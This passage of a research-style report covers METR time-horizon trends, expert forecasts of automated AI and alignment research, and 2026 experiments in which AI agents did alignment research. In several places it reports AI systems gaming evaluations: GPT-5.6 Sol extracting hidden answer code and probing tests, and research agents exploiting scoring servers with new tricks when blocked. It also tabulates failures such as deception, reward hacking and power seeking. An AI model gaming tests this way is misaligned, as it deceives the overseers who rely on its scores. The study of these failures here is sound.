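Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it reaches two weeks by the middle of 2027, so Anthropic's forecast that AI could do weeks-long tasks that year doesn't depend on the faster trends. The date for month-long tasks depends more on the choice of trend, with 14 months between the earliest and latest estimates.

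An error in the starting point moves the dates relatively little. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, each date in the table would fall one doubling time later, which is four months by Anthropic's figure. METR gave only a lower bound, so the true horizon may instead have been longer, which would make the dates earlier.

The choice of success rate matters more to the forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart at about 4 hours. A month of work is 5.4 doublings longer. The 80% horizon would reach a month around the start of 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in the spring of 2029 if it doubles every seven.

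Forecasters who relied on the slower trend have recently guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

### What METR could measure after March 2026

By the autumn of 2026, three of the four dates for a week-long horizon had passed, but METR couldn't check them with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. None of these tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Near that limit, a few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks.

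Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

The estimate of its 50% horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

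| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

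Forecasters can work around the missing tasks by inferring horizons from other benchmarks. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, uses an Anthropic index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This would be close to the week-long horizon that the faster trends predicted, but Todd inferred it without testing models on tasks of that length.

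On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

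These two tasks are closer to alignment research than most of METR's software tasks, because alignment researchers spend much of their time designing evaluations, and conceptual research is mostly judging arguments. The dates for week-long and month-long tasks may therefore be too early for this kind of work. Useless designs also take up reviewers' time, since METR's staff had to read them to identify them.

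METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, raises the opposite possibility, that the trend is getting steeper. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If time horizons had sped up by the same proportion, a doubling time of four months would have shrunk to about two.

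There are good reasons to leave that out of the extrapolation. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

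### Agents on research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well agents perform in a working laboratory. Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than such estimates predicted.

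In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, OpenAI estimated that AI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

A rough calculation shows that both accounts can be right. METR's curve has two unknowns, h and β, so OpenAI's two success rates for each month are enough to fit it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups gives these results:

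| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. The 80% horizon hardly changed, and the October value is close to Naam's. This suggests that agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

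The 80% figures are the weaker part of the calculation because they extrapolate to 15-minute tasks from a curve fitted to tasks of at least two hours. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers may give harder work to agents they now trust. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

There is a large gap between 2 hours 15 minutes at OpenAI in October and at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in March. Part of the gap arises because METR times people it compares to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. An experienced employee would need less time for the same work. Naam cites an estimate that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten. Real tasks are also messier than METR's, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

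If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working week in mid-2028 and a month in the spring of 2029, about two years later than if we extrapolate from METR's benchmark at four months per doubling. The OpenAI trend deserves little confidence because it rests on two points, but its tasks come from actual AI research. A company that wants to know when its own agents will complete week-long projects would do better to keep similar records than to rely on METR's chart.

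### What longer tasks mean for reviewers

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not forecast reviewers' workload. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up and solve them separately. A company could therefore multiply its research output by running more agents, even if their horizon stayed the same. This is another reason not to use the horizon's doubling time in the backlog formula.

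The horizon also leaves out the work of checking. METR's tasks come with software that tests whether an attempt passed. Suppose agents with a 50% horizon of one month hand over twenty month-long alignment projects. About ten will fail, and without such software someone has to find out which. Even METR needs people to review the runs that its software and staff flag as possible cheating, and an evaluation of about 1,000 runs usually takes at least one to two weeks. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

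For some work, a success rate of 50% or even 80% is far too low. Some tasks need at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile, particularly when the results are hard to verify, according to one of the method's main developers (METR, 2026). The fitted curve would put Opus 4.6's 98% horizon at about one minute. This estimate is unreliable because occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the curve, and METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates directly. But it does show that a model with a 12-hour horizon can still need almost all of its work checked.

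Longer horizons may not reduce human effort proportionally. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To estimate how much time a longer horizon saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them and checking their output. These records would also help forecast review load.

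As AI task horizons lengthen, each piece of work that arrives for review gets larger. An agent that runs a month-long project decides which data to exclude, which comparison to make and which failed runs to leave out of the report. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes one important choice for every hour the work would take a person, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it makes no mistakes in 98% of two-hour tasks, 67% of week-long tasks and 19% of month-long ones. A reviewer with time to examine ten choices could check every choice in a two-hour task but only 6% of those in a month-long one.

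When people divide a project into two-hour tasks for AI agents, they see each result before starting the next task and can stop a bad idea early. With a month-long task, they see only the finished report, in which later experiments already depend on the early choices. A company could have its agents pause for review at each stage, but the agents would then spend much of the month waiting for people.

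## Expert forecasts of automated AI and alignment research

Several forecasters have estimated when AI will take over coding or research from people. Most estimates fall between 2027 and 2032. Nearly all of them are about research that makes models more capable, so anyone who applies them to alignment research also has to estimate whether AI will take over that work earlier, later or at the same time.

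### The dated forecasts

AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an intern-level system. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its March 2028 target is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

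Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast a more drastic event, in which an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement. In May 2026 he put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. In *Import AI 458*, published that month, Clark (2026) explained his expectations with a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks into one score. In September, Clark, Pachocki, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others wrote in a paper on the pace of AI that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

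The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in August, when a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, added his. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa uses a model to forecast when nearly all AI research and development will be automated.

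Only one of these forecasters deals with alignment research specifically. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives separate dates for automating the work of carrying out alignment studies and the work of deciding what to study.

Two broader forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work. One is from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the other is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records.

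| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Conditions | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | Claimed as reached | By its own measurements, under human direction | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, under human supervision | Autumn 2025, repeated September 2026 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027, about 60% by end of 2028 | | May 2026 |
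| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | If tentative extrapolations hold | September 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allows for deliberate slowdowns | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Unclear whether it allows for deliberate slowdowns | April 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | August 2026 |
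| Kwa | AI does over 99% of AI research and development | Median 2032 | Current rates of progress, no deliberate slowdown | February 2026 |
| Africa | AI carries out nearly all well-specified alignment tasks | September 2026 to March 2027 | Mathematical work 6 to 12 months later | March 2026 |
| Africa | AI takes over the framing of alignment questions | Not before September 2027 | No sudden breakthrough | March 2026 |
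| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | If it arrives before 2100, which the panel thinks 80% likely | April–May 2026 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of event. The institute's panel was asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a panellist could expect an automated coder in 2028 and still answer 2050. Wording has a large effect even when the events are similar. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which academics' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

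Some people who take fast progress seriously also doubt the companies' own dates. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%.

### How the AI Futures forecast works

The AI Futures model has three stages. The first starts from METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's contribution to its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last. Each forecaster then chooses the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his choice from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

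The second stage covers research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher. The third stage covers the period after AI no longer needs human researchers.

The first stage has a serious weakness. Kwa found that one parameter, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other starting points, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The forecasters trust uplift most. In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now U and has to reach V, and U − 1 doubles every d months, the automated coder arrives after

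d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, roughly his lower bound | Spring 2030 |
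| Uplift is now 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Replacing programmers takes an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The biggest disagreement is about how much AI helps engineers now. Lowering the estimate of today's uplift from 4 to 1.04 delays the forecast date by two and a half years, whereas raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays it by less than four months. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's results, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated the uplift. Better measurement of today's uplift would narrow this forecast more than further debate about the required uplift.

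All three starting points gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift figures. One reader objected, more fundamentally, that an engineer who works twenty times faster with AI may still be indispensable, so no speedup by itself shows that AI could work alone.

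Kwa's model avoids several of these choices. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, does not use task length, and never reaches full automation. People do the tasks AI can't. If AI does a share f of the tasks, Amdahl's law implies that each hour of human work supports 1/(1 − f) times as much research as it would without AI. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. In the median run, f passes 99% in 2032, at which point each hour of human work supports more than 100 times as much research.

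In most runs of this model, research output grows to between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. If that growth is steady over the nine years from January 2026, output doubles every 9 to 13 months. A team whose reviewers could check eight times its current output would then start to build a backlog between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The estimate is rough because Kwa's "output" is an abstract quantity covering all AI research, and the number of alignment reports could grow faster or slower.

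### When people lose track of the research in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. By June 2027 in the story, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. The best still add some judgement, but when they propose an idea they often learn that the AI systems tested it weeks earlier. They work in shifts to keep up with the progress AI makes overnight. By September the company has an AI system that does research better than any person.

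Even its authors did not all share the scenario's forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030.

The forecasters have since compared the scenario with events. In April 2026 they estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the story, and in August 70 to 90%. They apply this to the automated coder by stretching the time since April 2025, which at 75% gives mid-2027. The same method can date the points at which OpenBrain's people fall behind:

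| Real pace compared with the story | Most researchers can't contribute (June 2027 in the story) | AI is better than any researcher (September 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 70% | May 2028 | October 2028 |

These dates are probably too early because they assume a single average pace, while the later months of the scenario depend more on how much AI speeds up research than on anything else. That speedup was well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began.

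### How well the forecasters have done

AI 2027's section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become far more useful and popular in those months. But AI 2027 also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened, and that public attention would rise, which the survey chosen to measure it didn't show.

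The group's models have been less stable than its scenario. With Lifland's inputs, the original AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted one in December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference came from expecting AI to help less before it fully automates coding, partly because the old model had a bug. New inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and limited computing power for experiments each added about a year. The forecasters say these changes to the model moved their views more than any new evidence about AI had. About three months later, evidence about AI moved their median forecasts earlier by more than a year.

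Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark results. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of task length looked much too cautious by March, and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have sometimes been too high, as in AI 2027. In an earlier exercise by METR and the institute, domain experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. It is too early to say whether they were right.

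OpenAI met its first target on time, but OpenAI itself defined the target and judged whether it had been met. According to OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully between February and July needed at least one human intervention. Even in October, its agents failed most tasks of that length. Saying that such a system "can" do days of a researcher's work means only that it sometimes succeeds.

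### Whether AI research will speed itself up

If AI accelerates its own development strongly enough, all these dates could move earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the effect would have to be. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help people find better algorithms. With staff and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. If the rate rises by less, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

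Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on the Epoch index. Existing data suggest that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. If research effort turns into better algorithms one for one, each point must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. This matches the threshold they report. They estimate from engineers' accounts of their own speedup that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched.

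Other writers also see only a modest effect so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Naam argued in September that agents' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's later figures weaken that claim, since success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

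The 9% estimate is uncertain. It may be too high, because engineers may overstate how much AI helps them, but the figure has also been rising. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They write that several things could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

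Human review could slow the feedback loop in which each AI model helps build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to generation time, which is how long the loop takes to complete once. Growth can run away towards infinity only if generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If people spend a month assessing each new model before it helps build the next, the loop can't take less than a month. This gives a company in a hurry another reason to cut the assessment short.

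Reviewers could fall behind even if AI never sustains its own acceleration. The AI Futures Project estimates that the Epoch index is rising by about 15 points a year. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, productivity would grow 3.6-fold in a year, doubling every six and a half months. If a team's reviewers could check eight times its present output, they would fall behind after about 19 months. The 9% may be wrong, however, and productivity isn't the same as the number of reports.

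### Whether alignment research will be automated later

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares five fields of safety research with five fields of capabilities research. Its author estimates the order in which AI will make these fields progress ten times as fast, but not when. Each field gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI can speed up the field more easily. The author combined personal judgements with ratings from three AI models, giving the personal judgements more weight. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

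Averaging the published scores for each factor shows where the gap of 1.24 points comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
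| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Short of labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

The two most heavily weighted factors, feedback and computing power, nearly cancel out, so the smaller factors decide the result. Capabilities researchers can tell more easily whether an idea worked, but they often have to wait for computing power, which extra AI labour doesn't supply. Even with no weight on feedback, capabilities would stay ahead by 0.08 points. The only single weight change that would reverse the order is raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to about 5.4.

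Scores for individual fields overlap more than the averages suggest. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93, and AI control, which tries to get safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy, scores 5.78. Both score higher than work on better pre-training algorithms, at 5.37. Alignment theory has the lowest score of the ten fields, at 4.04.

One commenter disputed the scores for task length. The commenter argued that capabilities researchers need to measure capability, and once models can do week-long tasks, the obvious test of a new model takes a very long time, while many alignment researchers can still learn something from tasks of minutes or hours. But task length has so little weight that capabilities would still lead by about 0.2 points even if safety scored a perfect 10 on it and capabilities scored 1.

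The commenter later decided the point belonged under feedback, which has more weight, and exempted two of the five capabilities fields. Researchers on training efficiency hold capability constant, and those on pre-training already have a quick measure of progress. If the other three fields got the lowest possible score for feedback, capabilities would again lead by about 0.2. The objection could therefore remove most of the gap, but the order would change only if the weights were different too. Since the author spent about a week on the model and is quite uncertain about the weights, a gap that small would mean very little.

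Africa divides alignment research by kind of work rather than by field. He expects AI to do almost all specified technical execution, such as running a set of tests on a new model or implementing a method from a paper, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He expects open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a particular behaviour, to follow.

Formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a question that someone can answer, is harder. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test and be confident it measures the right thing. Africa thinks AI can make people perhaps twice as fast at this by suggesting options, but expects no large change within 18 months. He expects strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions matter, to be the last thing AI takes over.

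His evidence is stronger for execution than for formalization or judgement. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin, and his case on judgement relies mainly on what AI companies have not claimed. Later results mostly agree with him. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote. His date for execution looks optimistic for longer tasks, given how often OpenAI's agents still failed in October.

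However, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary findings by P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, whereas nobody can yet verify which alignment questions will matter. Africa himself thinks that new ways of checking alignment claims could make formalization much easier to automate, perhaps with little warning.

### What the order means for reviewers

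If AI speeds up capabilities research first, alignment reports accumulate slowly but the models they describe change quickly. In the Effective Altruism Forum post's scenario, capabilities research goes ten times as fast from 2030, and alignment research only from 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as in twenty years at today's pace, while alignment research would make about two years' worth. Reviewers would have time to read every safety assessment, but the models would be far more advanced than those their methods were built for, so the difficulty of the work would exceed their capacity before the volume did. OpenAI warns that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

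If alignment research speeds up before other AI research, or at the same time, reviewers face many more reports and sooner have more than they can review. But if alignment research speeds up first, they also get better tools while the models are still fairly familiar.

A field that progresses slowly can also have a long review queue. The scores are estimates of how much AI will advance each field, and agents can write many papers on alignment theory without advancing it. Poor feedback makes this worse because neither the agents nor their reviewers can tell which papers are good.

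Under Africa's forecast, senior researchers would have to frame the questions as well as judge the answers. If a researcher spends four hours making a question precise and five hours reviewing the agents' study, she can handle four studies in a 40-hour week, however fast the agents are. No backlog builds up as long as she reviews each study before starting another. If agents framed the questions too, she could review eight studies a week, but the agents might produce hundreds. Africa doesn't expect agents to be good at framing questions before September 2027. If a company let them do it earlier, more of the studies awaiting her review would answer the wrong question.

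## Experiments with AI systems that do alignment research

Several experiments in 2026 tested how much research AI agents can do with little human help, which forecasters have mostly had to guess. Agents did better than the people they were compared with on alignment problems where a program can score the result, but failed on two open-ended AI research questions without such a score. Review load depends more on who checked the agents' work and how long the checking took than on these results, and the experimenters recorded much less about that.

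### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't yet study this directly, so they use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the future system. The small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and the larger model learns from the labels. The aim, called weak-to-strong supervision, is to find training methods that let the larger model outperform the small one rather than copy its mistakes.

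Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and published the results in April 2026. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

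Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored its predictions. Each also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. They made much less progress, but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

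The comparison favours the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of predictions, so some of their gains may have come from choosing whatever happened to suit the test data.

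The agents' methods had mixed results when tested in new settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, where the best human-tuned method recovered half as much. Another leading method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

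Anthropic calls the method in that last trial the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it was one that had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of extracting a signal from the larger model, and they suspect the signal wasn't clear enough. The trial shows that a method can score well on a small problem and have no measurable benefit on the system a company wants to improve, though a single trial can't show that the agents' discoveries generally fail on large models.

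The researchers used the score to tell which methods worked, but they had to check whether the agents had cheated to get it. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and instructed the larger model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions would have helped only with an extremely strict limit of around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

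Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. They don't say how many hours this took, which is the most important number for forecasting review load. If checking 800 hours of agents' work took 20 hours, one reviewer working 40 hours a week could keep up with nine or ten agents running day and night, but only about one if it took 200 hours.

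### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. The agents had to find a way to train it to behave better.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
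|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
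| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor checked that the code followed the rules, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. If both approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring.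 The agents shared their results and started again.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. The program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those percentages. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34%, and one that failed to improve even one of them would score zero.

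Combining benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The first score alone would have misled a reviewer about how well the method worked.

The methods from the main experiment generalized better. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another test, an AI auditor invented scenarios and talked with each model. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

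The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check was loose. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed because the drops were within the margin of error. A higher ranking also didn't always mean safer behaviour. When the AI auditor tested four of the methods for deception, one from the middle of the rankings did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues didn't have enough data to say why.

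In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but it doesn't show that the agent's model was nearly as safe as the released one, because the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

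### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven. On jailbreaks it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and on sycophancy 26%, compared with 12%. On average, the team of agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

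The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents also benefited from luck because they tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best. If scores vary by a few points from chance alone, a team that submits 150 methods will usually have a higher best score than an equally good team that submits far fewer. The people may not have been the strongest researchers in the field, and researchers at leading companies might have had more time and resources.

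A fairer test would let people run experiments and revise their ideas for as long as the agents did. It would also cost far more, because the researchers were paid $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training. The experiment does show that a company can afford to try many more ideas with agents than with people. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

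### What people checked in August

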